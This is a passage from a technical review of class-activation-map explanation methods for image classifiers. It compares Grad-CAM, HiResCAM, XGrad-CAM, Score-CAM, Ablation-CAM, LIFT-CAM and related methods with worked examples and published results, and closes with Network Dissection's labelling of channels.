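Draelos and Carin traced the problem to the order of the operations. A single weight can stretch a feature map or flip its sign, but it cannot change the relative values within it. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

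h(p) = Σ_k ∂y/∂A_k(p) · A_k(p).

In the example this gives (6, −3, 0, 0), and a final ReLU leaves only the first position nonzero. Like Grad-CAM, HiResCAM gives the same map after any change of basis, because the map's value at each position, before the ReLU, is the inner product of a gradient vector and an activation vector.

### Mixed channels and pure channels

A polysemantic channel's gradient can easily have opposite signs at different positions in the image. Suppose channel 1 responds to cat faces and car fronts, as in the earlier example, and channel 2 responds to fur. The next layer uses channel 2 to distinguish cats from cars. It has a cat unit, max(0, A_1 + 4A_2 − 4), and a car unit, max(0, A_1 − 4A_2). The "cat" score is twice the sum of the cat unit over all positions, minus the sum of the car unit.

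| | Cat face | Car front | Background | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (cat face or car front) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 (fur) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later cat unit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later car unit | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for channel 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for channel 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (weights 1/4 and 3) | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 14 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

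The background gradients follow the usual convention that a ReLU has slope zero at zero. The score is 6 − 3 = 3. The later layer has separated cat from car perfectly, yet the Grad-CAM map still shows the car as weak evidence for "cat" because the average mixes the channel's effect as a cat detector with its effect as a car detector.

A channel with a single meaning can have the same gradient. In dextrocardia, the heart lies on the right side of the chest instead of the left. A network that detects it from X-rays might have a channel that responds only to heart tissue. Because the class depends on where the heart is, a flattened dense layer could give heart activation on the patient's right the weight 2 and activation on the left the weight −1. If the heart straddles the midline, the feature map is again (3, 3, 0, 0) and the gradient is again (2, −1, 0, 0), so Grad-CAM highlights both sides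 equally, as before.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

For a network that flattens its last feature maps and ends in one dense layer, the score is y = b + Σ_k Σ_p w_k(p) A_k(p). The gradient of y with respect to A_k(p) is w_k(p), so the HiResCAM value at p equals p's contribution to the score, and the whole map sums to the score minus the bias b. Draelos and Carin prove this guarantee and also show that HiResCAM, like Grad-CAM, reduces to CAM at the last layer of a CAM network.

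Draelos and Carin state that the guarantee doesn't cover networks with several dense layers, such as the standard VGG-16, or maps from earlier layers. In the cat-and-car table, for example, HiResCAM has the right signs, but its values add up to 11 while the score is 3. The difference is 8 because the cat unit subtracts a constant 4, which the score doubles, and multiplying gradients by activations leaves constants out. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend CAM on a network built for it, or HiResCAM on a network with a single dense layer at the end.

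The experiments used a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, modified to end in one dense layer without average pooling, because the two methods would have given identical maps on the ordinary versions. Grad-CAM differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes of photographs, most of all for aeroplanes and birds. HiResCAM's error was zero by construction, so the comparison measures only how far Grad-CAM deviates. In examples from a third network, trained on chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might wrongly conclude that the network had used irrelevant organs.

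### How much of the gradient the average keeps

*SVD-Fusion CAM* states the objection as a general inequality. Let G be the matrix of gradients, with a row for each of the Z positions and a column for each channel. Averaging a column amounts to projecting it onto the uniform vector (1, …, 1). Grad-CAM in effect replaces G with a matrix W_GC whose rows all equal the average row of G.

If the activations change by a small amount ΔA, the score changes by approximately Σ_p Σ_k G(p,k) ΔA_k(p). The total of a heat map with fixed weights W changes by the same expression with W in place of G. Proposition 1 first bounds the difference between the two:

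|error| ≤ ‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The bound is the worst case over all changes of a given size, so Grad-CAM may do better for a particular change.

The rest of the proposition uses the singular value decomposition, which writes G as a sum of terms σ_i u_i v_iᵀ in order of size. Each term combines one spatial pattern u_i with one mixture of channels v_i. Keeping the first k terms gives the matrix Ĝ_k, which makes the bound as small as any matrix of rank k can. Grad-CAM's matrix has rank one, because all its columns are multiples of the uniform vector. Hence

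‖G − W_GC‖ ≥ ‖G − Ĝ_1‖,

with equality if and only if the uniform vector, scaled to length one, is a leading spatial pattern of G. The paper's abstract gives the condition for equality as a spatially flat gradient, but the proposition requires less. If the largest pattern is flat and the smaller ones are not, Grad-CAM matches the best rank-one approximation, and both have an error. Only a completely flat gradient reduces Grad-CAM's error to zero.

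Averaging keeps a share of the squared gradient equal to Z Σ_k α_k² divided by the sum of all squared gradients. For the gradient (2, −1, 0, 0), this share is 4 × (1/16) / 5, or 5%. In real networks, *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports that the leading pattern at the deepest layer accounted for 30% of the squared gradient in the median brain scan and 35% in the median photograph. Averaging keeps only the uniform pattern, which cannot account for more than the leading one, so Grad-CAM typically discarded at least about two thirds of the squared gradient.

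The gradient probably varied across the image because the test used the layer's values from before its activation function, whose slope varies with its input. Both networks were EfficientNets, which normally end in average pooling, so the gradient should be flat when measured after the activation function. The loss from averaging can therefore depend on whether the software uses values from before or after an activation function.

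The paper's proposed method uses the entries of Ĝ_k as weights that vary over the image, with k between 1 and 3. HiResCAM is the limiting case that keeps all of G. The full version also combines maps from a coarse and a finer layer. The researchers tested it on 859 brain scans with tumours covering about 3% of the image on average, and on 1,401 photographs with labelled objects covering 44%. In the table, "lift" is the share of the heat map inside the target divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform map has a lift of 1.

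| Method | Lift, scans | Lift, photographs | Brightest point in target, scans | Brightest point in target, photographs | Overlap with target, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 1.53 | 19.9% | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 1.63 | 25.4% | 91.4% | 34.8% |
| SVD weights, one layer | 2.19 | 1.72 | 25.8% | 91.2% | 29.0% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 1.71 | 43.3% | 94.7% | 26.1% |

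Letting the weights vary over the image helps most when the target is small. On photographs, Grad-CAM has the best overlap of the four methods because its diffuse map covers more of a large object. The jump to 43.3% on brain scans comes from the finer layer, where a pituitary tumour occupies an average of 12.7 cells of the 30×30 grid, compared with 0.9 cells of the coarse 8×8 grid. The finer layer helped only when the weights varied over the image, and it made a comparable method with one weight per channel slightly worse.

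Proposition 1 cannot explain why the SVD weights had a higher lift than HiResCAM, since HiResCAM has no first-order error. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the choice of k as trading fidelity for concentration. Unlike Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, their method's map can change when a channel is rescaled and the next layer undoes the rescaling, because the singular vectors change.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

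In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that cannot use the bottom of the image, so part of the right answer about which pixels affect its output is known in advance. They modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps had 14×14 positions, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the first dense layer. The receptive fields of the upper five rows still extend some way down the image, but the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, 24% of its area, cannot influence the output. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of images correctly, against 71.5% for the same design without the weights fixed at zero.

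Each test image showed two animals of the same species, one above the other, with the lower one mostly or entirely in the blind zone. One set of 100 joined pairs of ImageNet photographs, and an image generator produced the other 100. Taimeskhanov and colleagues scored each heat map by dividing the norm of the part in the blind zone by the norm of the whole map, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A correct map would score zero. All the other methods in the table apply a single weight to each feature map, though they compute that weight in different ways.

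| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

These percentages are ratios of norms, so 22.7% is not the share of Grad-CAM's brightness that lay in the blind zone. A completely uniform map would score about 49%. Grad-CAM's lower score is better, but it still highlighted an animal in the blind zone.

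In the lower nine rows, the gradient is exactly zero, but the channels still respond to the animal. Grad-CAM computes its weights from the upper rows, where the gradient is not zero, and applies them to the whole feature map. HiResCAM multiplies the lower activations by zero, so it avoids this error even though its formal guarantee doesn't cover networks with several dense layers, like this one.

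HiResCAM produces a different error here. Its enlarged map is blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% cannot affect the network's output. Information from the area in between reaches the upper rows through their receptive fields, so HiResCAM displays it higher in the image than where it came from.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer whose weights for the lower half are zero. If the other weights are independent normal random numbers with variance τ² and there are K > 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value at position p is at least

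((K − 20)/√K) · √(n/16π) · (τ²/Z) · ‖x(p)‖,

where n is the number of positions after pooling and ‖x(p)‖ is the norm of the image patch. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network cannot see.

This result depends largely on the final ReLU. In a random network, any set of linear weights is as likely as the same set with all signs reversed, and reversing them flips the sign of the map, so the map's expected value before the ReLU is zero. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM's formula does not guarantee that unseen regions stay dark. The experiment provides the evidence that this matters in a trained network.

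In a second test, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) arranged four images in a grid and gave each its own classifier, which had no connection to the other three images. The top left and bottom right images belonged to the same class, and Grad-CAM's explanation of the top left classifier's output also highlighted the bottom right image. An earlier version, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), found that most methods based on weighted activations had this problem at the final layer, while methods based on backpropagation to the pixels did not. Grad-CAM's weights seem to reflect the combination of channels that the network associates with the class, and the map highlights that combination wherever it occurs, whether or not the classifier uses it there.

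### The evidence in Grad-CAM's favour

Both of these tests used networks with cut connections, but in ordinary networks Grad-CAM usually locates objects well. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with c-MWP, an earlier method that traces a class score back through the network. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM's localisation error on AlexNet was 68.3%, against 92.6% for c-MWP. In another test, which required a method to place its brightest point on the named object or correctly report the object as absent, Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58% of cases and c-MWP in 60.30%. Grad-CAM maps were also a better starting point than CAM maps for training a network to outline objects, with an overlap of 49.6% against 44.6%.

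Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM had a similar advantage over HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects, at 29.4% versus 28.9% on one network and 31.8% versus 29.1% on the other. For most classes, crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object.

But Draelos and Carin argue that a map's overlap with the object cannot show whether the explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks and will overlap poorly with the train. One of the variations on Grad-CAM that Selvaraju and colleagues tested supports this argument. Replacing the gradients with their absolute values reduced the localisation error from 59.65% to 58.19%, even though it discards the difference between evidence for the class and evidence against it.

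A more direct test is to cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between these changes and the heat map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. But all four correlations are low, and averaging can't be the main reason, since CAM's correlation is low even though its map adds up exactly to its network's score. For a network that answers questions about images, Grad-CAM's correlation was much higher, at 0.60.

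Grad-CAM also passes both checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested whether explanations change when random numbers replace a network's trained weights, and when the network is trained on randomly assigned labels. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned. Plain gradients passed too, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

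*SVD-Fusion CAM* repeated the first check on brain scans, randomising only the final classifier. Grad-CAM's new maps had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the old ones, compared with 0.27 for HiResCAM and 1.00 for Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class. These checks rule out maps that merely trace the edges in a photograph, but they do not test whether the highlighted positions influenced the score, so Grad-CAM can pass them and still highlight an animal in the blind zone.

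## Which explanation methods do treat channels as separate units?

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heat map in every channel basis. Many related methods add a step that acts on one channel at a time, such as dropping its negative gradients or switching it off, so rewriting the same network in another basis can change their heat maps.

In the cat-and-car network, the mixed channels a_1 and a_2 have the feature maps 4, 0, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 0, 4, and the cat score is the difference between their means, 2 − 1 = 1. The pure cat and car units, r_1 = a_1 − a_2 and r_2 = a_2, have the feature maps 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 4. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do not highlight the car with either pair.

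### Dropping the negative gradients

Let G_k(p) stand for the gradient ∂y/∂A_k(p). Grad-CAM++, a popular variant designed to locate several objects of the same class, replaces Grad-CAM's plain average with

α_k = Σ_p c_k(p) · max(0, G_k(p)).

The coefficients c_k(p) weight some positions more than others. Most software computes them as c_k(p) = 1 / (2 + G_k(p) · Σ_q A_k(q)).

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that the coefficients hardly matter. When they ran VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs, the coefficients clustered around 1/2. A few outliers went as low as about −1.4 million because the denominator sometimes comes close to zero. They also found errors in the derivation of the formula. The derivation treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations, and tries to determine many of them from a single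 equation per class.

Because its coefficients are nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ amounts to Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas call this simpler method Grad-CAM+ and note that some software already uses it under the name Grad-CAM. They multiplied 4,219 photographs by their heat maps and ran the network on the results. The class probability averaged 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with Grad-CAM+. The factors were 1.27 and 1.25 when they computed the maps from gradients of the probability instead of the score. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dropping the negative gradients.

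This is also the step that depends on the basis. In the cat-and-car network, it removes channel 2 from the sum and makes the car as bright as the cat, but with the pure units it changes nothing.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted finer maps from earlier layers, to locate objects more precisely. Their method multiplies each activation by the positive part of its own gradient:

h(p) = Σ_k max(0, G_k(p)) · A_k(p).

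This is HiResCAM with a max added. The car is again as bright as the cat in the mixed channels and dark in the pure units.

A map that ignores negative gradients cannot leave a region dark where the evidence against a class outweighs the evidence for it. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) tested several methods on the class that a ResNet-18 ranked least likely for an image: yellow lady's slipper, an orchid. A good explanation of that class should not highlight the tiger cat or the boxer dog in the image. Cai lists Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM among the methods that can fail this test, and describes them as good at locating the foreground but unreliable as explanations.

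### Dividing by a channel's total activation

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) bases XGrad-CAM on two requirements for the heat map. "Sensitivity" requires channel k's total contribution to the map, α_k Σ_p A_k(p), to equal the drop in the score from setting that channel to zero. "Conservation" requires the whole map to add up to the score.

Fu and colleagues prove that in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs,

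y = Σ_k Σ_p G_k(p) A_k(p) + ε,

where ε comes from the bias terms of later layers. Setting channel k to zero then lowers the score by Σ_p G_k(p) A_k(p) + ζ_k. The extra term ζ_k is the change in what the other channels and the biases contribute once channel k is gone. Ignoring ε and ζ_k gives the weight

α_k = Σ_p G_k(p) A_k(p) / Σ_p A_k(p),

which is an average of the gradients in which positions count in proportion to the channel's activation.

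Ignoring ζ_k means accepting the separate-effect claim, because ζ_k is zero if the rest of the network contributes the same amount with and without channel k. Fu and colleagues measured ζ_k on 1,000 images in five common networks. In the last layers, it was small on average compared with the effects of removing channels, so the claim is a reasonable approximation there. For individual channels, usually unimportant ones, ζ_k could still be large relative to the effect of removing the channel.

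If the gradient is flat, XGrad-CAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM and does not depend on the basis. If the gradient varies, dividing by total activation affects the map. In the earlier example with a fur channel, the cat-and-car channel has the feature map 3, 3, 0, 0 and the gradient 2, −1, 0, 0. The fur channel has the feature map 1, 0, 0, 0 and the gradient 8, 4, 0, 0. The XGrad-CAM weights are 3/6 = 0.5 and 8/1 = 8, so the map is 9.5, 1.5, 0, 0, and the car counts in favour of "cat".

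If we replace the channels with a pure car unit, r_1 = a_1 − 3a_2, and a pure cat unit, r_2 = a_2, the weights become −1 and 14. The map becomes 14, −3, 0, 0, which is also the HiResCAM map, and the car now counts as evidence against "cat". The maps before and after the change both add up to 11, but how XGrad-CAM distributes this total over the image depends on the basis.

### Masking the image or removing a channel

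Other methods don't use gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Score-CAM* that a channel with a large gradient may have little effect on the output. In their example with three feature maps, the one with the highest Grad-CAM weight marked the region that raised the score least when they gave the network each region alone.

Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it. It then runs the network on the masked image and computes

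s_k = y(masked image k) − y(baseline image),  α_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The weight therefore measures the effect of an image region, and the channel only determines which region. Two channels with the same feature map always get the same weight, even if the network uses one as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it.

All the weights are positive, so channels cannot cancel each other. In the cat-and-car network, the two weights add up to one, which gives the car the value 4 and the cat 4α_1. The car is therefore brighter than the cat whatever scores the masked images get. A change to the pure units changes both the masks and the maps that the method adds up.

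Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the image alone and set one channel to zero inside the network. If y₋ₖ is the score without channel k, the weight is

α_k = (y − y₋ₖ) / y.

Setting channel 1 to zero lowers the cat score from 1 to −1, and setting channel 2 to zero raises it from 1 to 2. The weights are therefore 2 and −1, and the map is 8, 0, 0, 4. With the pure units, the weights are 1 and 0, and the map is 4, 0, 0, 0. The results differ because setting a_1 to zero while keeping a_2 is a different intervention from setting r_1 to zero while keeping r_2.

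The table shows how bright the car is compared with the cat. Its Score-CAM values are calculated by assuming that the baseline score is zero and that each object, when a mask keeps it, activates the network exactly as it did in the full image.

| Method | Step that acts on single channels | Car ÷ cat, mixed channels | Car ÷ cat, pure units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | None | 0 | 0 |
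| XGrad-CAM | Division by total activation | 0 (flat gradient) | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM | Removal of negative gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Score-CAM | Mask made from one feature map | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| Ablation-CAM | Setting one channel to zero | 0.5 | 0 |

Ablation-CAM highlights the car in the mixed channels even though the score is linear and every measured drop is correct. This happens because a channel's total effect already includes its activation, and the method multiplies that effect by the activations again. In a CAM network, removing channel k lowers the score y by w_k F_k, so Ablation-CAM weights the channel by w_k F_k / y, where CAM uses w_k. Multiplying a channel by ten and dividing by ten in the next layer therefore changes the map, even though the score stays the same. Score-CAM has the same problem, because the rescaling changes the feature map but not its mask.

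### When two channels do the same job

Removing one channel at a time can also miss joint effects. Suppose the score is y = max(a_1, a_2) and a_1 = a_2 = 1, as if a network had two dog-face channels and either one were enough. Removing either channel leaves the score at 1, so Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of zero and produces a blank map. Removing both lowers the score by 1. The separate-effect claim fails because removing channel 1 lowers the score only if channel 2 has already been removed.

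The gradient does not help either, because it is undefined at the tie and becomes 1 for the first channel and 0 for the second if a_1 rises to 1.01.

Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint result among several contributors. The **Shapley value**, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, lets the players of a cooperative game join one after another and records how much each one adds on joining. A player's value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. If the players are K channels and v(S) is the score when only the channels in the set S are switched on, channel k receives

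φ_k = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain k. In the example, the channel that joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives one half.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- A player that never adds anything receives nothing.
- Two players that always add the same amount receive the same value.
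- The values add up to the difference between the result with all players and the result with none.
- If the game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values in the two games.

None of these conditions determines who the players are. With r_1 = a_1 − a_2 = 0 and r_2 = a_2 = 1, the same score becomes

y = r_2 + max(0, r_1).

Now r_2 receives 1 and r_1 receives nothing. The separate-effect claim was false for the channels but is true for these units, because the score is a sum of one function of r_1 and one function of r_2. Adding a duplicate channel also changes the division. If the network had an exact copy of channel 1, each of the three channels would receive a third of the score, so channel 2's share would fall from a half to a third even though channel 2 itself had not changed.

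### Channels as players, or positions as players

In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) use the channels' Shapley values as weights for the heat map. They treat channels as the players in the Shapley calculation on the grounds that each feature map should represent "distinct high-level semantic information", which is close to the claim that each channel encodes one concept. The formula works for any units that one can switch on and off.

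Calculating the Shapley values exactly would require the score for every subset of channels, which is impossible with hundreds of channels. Jung and Oh's method, LIFT-CAM, approximates them in one backward pass using an existing technique, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each activation with a reference value, here zero, and replaces the slope of each nonlinear step with the average slope between the reference and actual values. The resulting weights always add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with all channels at zero. Jung and Oh prove that these weights equal the Shapley values if the rest of the network is linear, as it is after the last convolutional stage of a ResNet.

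In other networks the method is only an approximation, and it does poorly on the max example. If the network computes the maximum as a_2 + max(0, a_1 − a_2), the input to the ReLU is zero with or without the channels, so DeepLIFT gives the whole score to one channel instead of half to each.

The approximation was close on VGG-16. Jung and Oh estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders for 500 images from each of three datasets, and compared them with each method's weights. A cosine similarity of 1 means the weights are proportional to the Shapley values. Average Drop is the average percentage by which the class probability falls when the input image is multiplied by the heat map, so lower is better.

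| Method | Similarity to Shapley values, three datasets | Average Drop, ImageNet | Average Drop, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.92–0.98 | 29.15% | 17.15% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.89–0.97 | 29.41% | 25.49% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.40–0.49 | 31.89% | 30.73% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.33–0.41 | 31.36% | 30.04% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.33–0.41 | 30.53% | 17.20% |
| Score-CAM | 0.16–0.20 | 29.91% | 17.49% |

The low similarities of Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM are not necessarily errors, because their weights are slopes, whereas a Shapley value is a channel's total contribution. In a CAM network the slope is w_k/Z and the Shapley value is w_k F_k, so the two vectors can point in different directions even though both are exactly right. Like Ablation-CAM, LIFT-CAM multiplies each channel's total contribution by its activations, and it gives the same map, 8, 0, 0, 4, for the mixed channels of the cat-and-car network.

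Methods whose weights are closer to the Shapley values don't consistently get better Average Drop scores either. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM++ scores almost the same as LIFT-CAM despite having very different weights, while Ablation-CAM has weights similar to LIFT-CAM's but scores much worse. Some evidence does favour Shapley weights, though. When Jung and Oh estimated them from 100 random orders instead of one, Average Drop on PASCAL VOC improved from 22.93% to 16.71%.

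Cai also explains heat maps with Shapley values but treats positions as the players. Each player is the whole activation vector at one position, so a coalition is a set of positions with all their channels. Cai approximates the score by a linear function around the actual activations. Adding position p to any coalition then changes the score by the same amount, Σ_k G_k(p) A_k(p), so this amount is p's Shapley value. It is also the HiResCAM value at p. Grad-CAM replaces each gradient with its channel's mean, so its values are generally not Shapley values, but they are when each channel's gradient is the same at every position.

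Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term that accounts for how the gradients change as activations disappear, then averages over positions as Grad-CAM does. With a ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a combined score for confidence, consistency and compactness rose only slightly, from 78.64 to 78.77.

When the players are positions, the choice of channel basis no longer matters. Setting a(p) to zero also sets M a(p) to zero, so every coalition has the same score before and after the change of basis. The credit each position gets still depends on the grid's resolution. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) also masks positions. It points out that when gradients vary over the image, Grad-CAM can give credit to a position that contributes nothing. Its method avoids this by averaging gradients along a path from a blank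 background to the actual activations.

### What real changes in the output can show

The best argument for masking and ablation is that they measure how the output changes, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a channel has activation a = 2 and the score is y = min(1, a). The gradient is zero because the score has reached its limit, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight. Removing the channel lowers the score from 1 to 0, and Ablation-CAM measures that full drop. DeepLIFT also assigns the channel a contribution of 1, by multiplying the average slope between 0 and 2, which is one half, by the activation of 2.

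This advantage exists only if there are nonlinear steps above the chosen layer. At the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, the score is a linear function of the channels, so the gradient already gives the exact effect of any change. On VGG-16, the measured differences are modest. Jung and Oh revealed the pixels of 1,000 images in order of their brightness in the heat map and averaged the class probability as the pixels were revealed. The average was 0.469 for Ablation-CAM and 0.443 for Grad-CAM.

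Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are slow because they run the network once for every channel. Cai estimates that Score-CAM would take more than 32 hours on the ImageNet validation set with a ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) groups similar feature maps to save time, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes a version of Ablation-CAM that does the same. These faster versions test groups of channels instead of single channels.

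A more basic objection is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. A photograph that fades to black outside a soft blob is unusual, and setting one channel in a layer to zero may create a combination of activations that no real image produces. The change in the score then reflects both the lost information and the network's reaction to an unfamiliar input. The problem is worse for Shapley values, because on average about half the channels are off when a new one is added. It also affects experiments that ablate a channel with a known concept to test what the channel does.

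It also affects the evidence for these methods. Wang and colleagues report an Average Drop of 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM on 2,000 images, but Score-CAM chooses its weights by running the network on masked images, and Average Drop tests the map in much the same way. Average Drop is also easy to game. Cai cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method that gets a nearly perfect score by highlighting all but one pixel equally. In *MetaCAM*, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) test maps by filling in removed pixels from their neighbours instead of blacking them out, which makes the altered images less strange. They found that each method's performance depended on the image, the class and the network.

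## How closely do single channels match labelled visual concepts?

Methods that score or switch off one channel at a time often rest on the assumption that each channel has its own meaning. Szegedy and colleagues questioned this assumption in 2013 because random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as single units. For each mixture, they drew a random vector v and found the held-out images with the largest inner product v · φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of the layer's activations for image x.

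In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit favoured digits with a rounded stroke at the bottom, and one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers also compared single units with random directions in AlexNet, using photographs, and concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, not in single units.

The evidence consisted of short rows of images that the researchers judged by eye. Such rows may look coherent for almost any direction. If a layer gives similar images similar activations, the images with the highest values along a direction will often resemble each other, whatever the images with lower values look like. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that looking at the top images does not explain how a unit behaves on the rest.

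### How Network Dissection scores a channel

Bau and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a numerical score, using a method called Network Dissection. It treats each channel as if it were meant to outline one concept in photographs, and measures how well its outlines match labelled ones. The labels come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which merges several older collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours, 47 textures, and hundreds of objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

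The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on every image in Broden and collect the channel's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold T_k that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it reaches T_k. Call the marked area M_k.
4. For each concept c with the labelled area L_c, compute the **intersection over union** (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them: IoU = |M_k ∩ L_c| / |M_k ∪ L_c|. Both counts run over the whole dataset, except for images without any labels of the concept's category.
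5. Give the channel the label of the concept with the highest IoU. If this IoU is above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector of the concept.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, which Bau and colleagues call the number of "unique detectors". Six channels labelled "lamp" therefore add only one to the score.

An IoU of 1 would mean a perfect match, so 0.04 is a lenient cut-off. Suppose a small dataset has 200,000 pixels. A channel marks 0.5% of them, or 1,000, and dogs also cover 1,000. If the two areas share 77 pixels, their union has 1,923 and the IoU is 77/1,923, just over 0.04. The channel counts as a dog detector, although it misses 923 of the 1,000 dog pixels and marks 923 pixels that show something else.

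The cut-off rules out chance overlap. Two unrelated areas of this size would share about 5 pixels, for an IoU of 0.0025. The cut-off can also be harder to reach for large concepts, because the marked area has a fixed size. If dogs covered 20,000 pixels, the IoU would be only 0.05 even if all 1,000 marked pixels lay on dogs. A low IoU can therefore mean that a channel responds to many other things, or to only a small part of a common concept.

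Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off alters how many channels count as detectors but not how networks rank. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for estimating what share of channels has a clear meaning.

### Do people accept the labels?

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues first identified which channels people could describe in an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes. Annotators in the 2014 scene study had already written short descriptions of the same network's channels. New raters saw 15 images for each channel, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether the description fitted most of them. They accepted the descriptions of 194 of the 256 channels in conv5, the last convolutional layer.

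For these channels, the raters then judged the automatic labels and the human descriptions without knowing which was which.

| Layer | Channels with an accepted description | Human descriptions that fitted | Automatic labels that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

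At conv5, 71% of the 194 channels is about 138, or 54% of the layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended study by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), reports that the automatic labels at this layer fitted 86% of the time for scenes and 75% for objects, but only 39% for textures. Broden has too few words for the simple patterns that people described in conv1.

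The check covers only the strongest activations, as Zeiler and Fergus's pictures do. It therefore supports part of the one-concept claim, that a channel responds to a recognisable pattern, but does not test whether the channel responds to anything else.

### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues randomly rotated AlexNet's channels to test the 2013 claim. The 80% drop in unique detectors contradicts it, because if meaningful directions were everywhere, a rotation would replace some concepts with others but leave their number about the same. With partial rotations, the number of unique detectors fell gradually as the angle grew.

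The extended study repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. Both networks lost many of their detectors. The researchers also tested whether a network can learn from rotated channels. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

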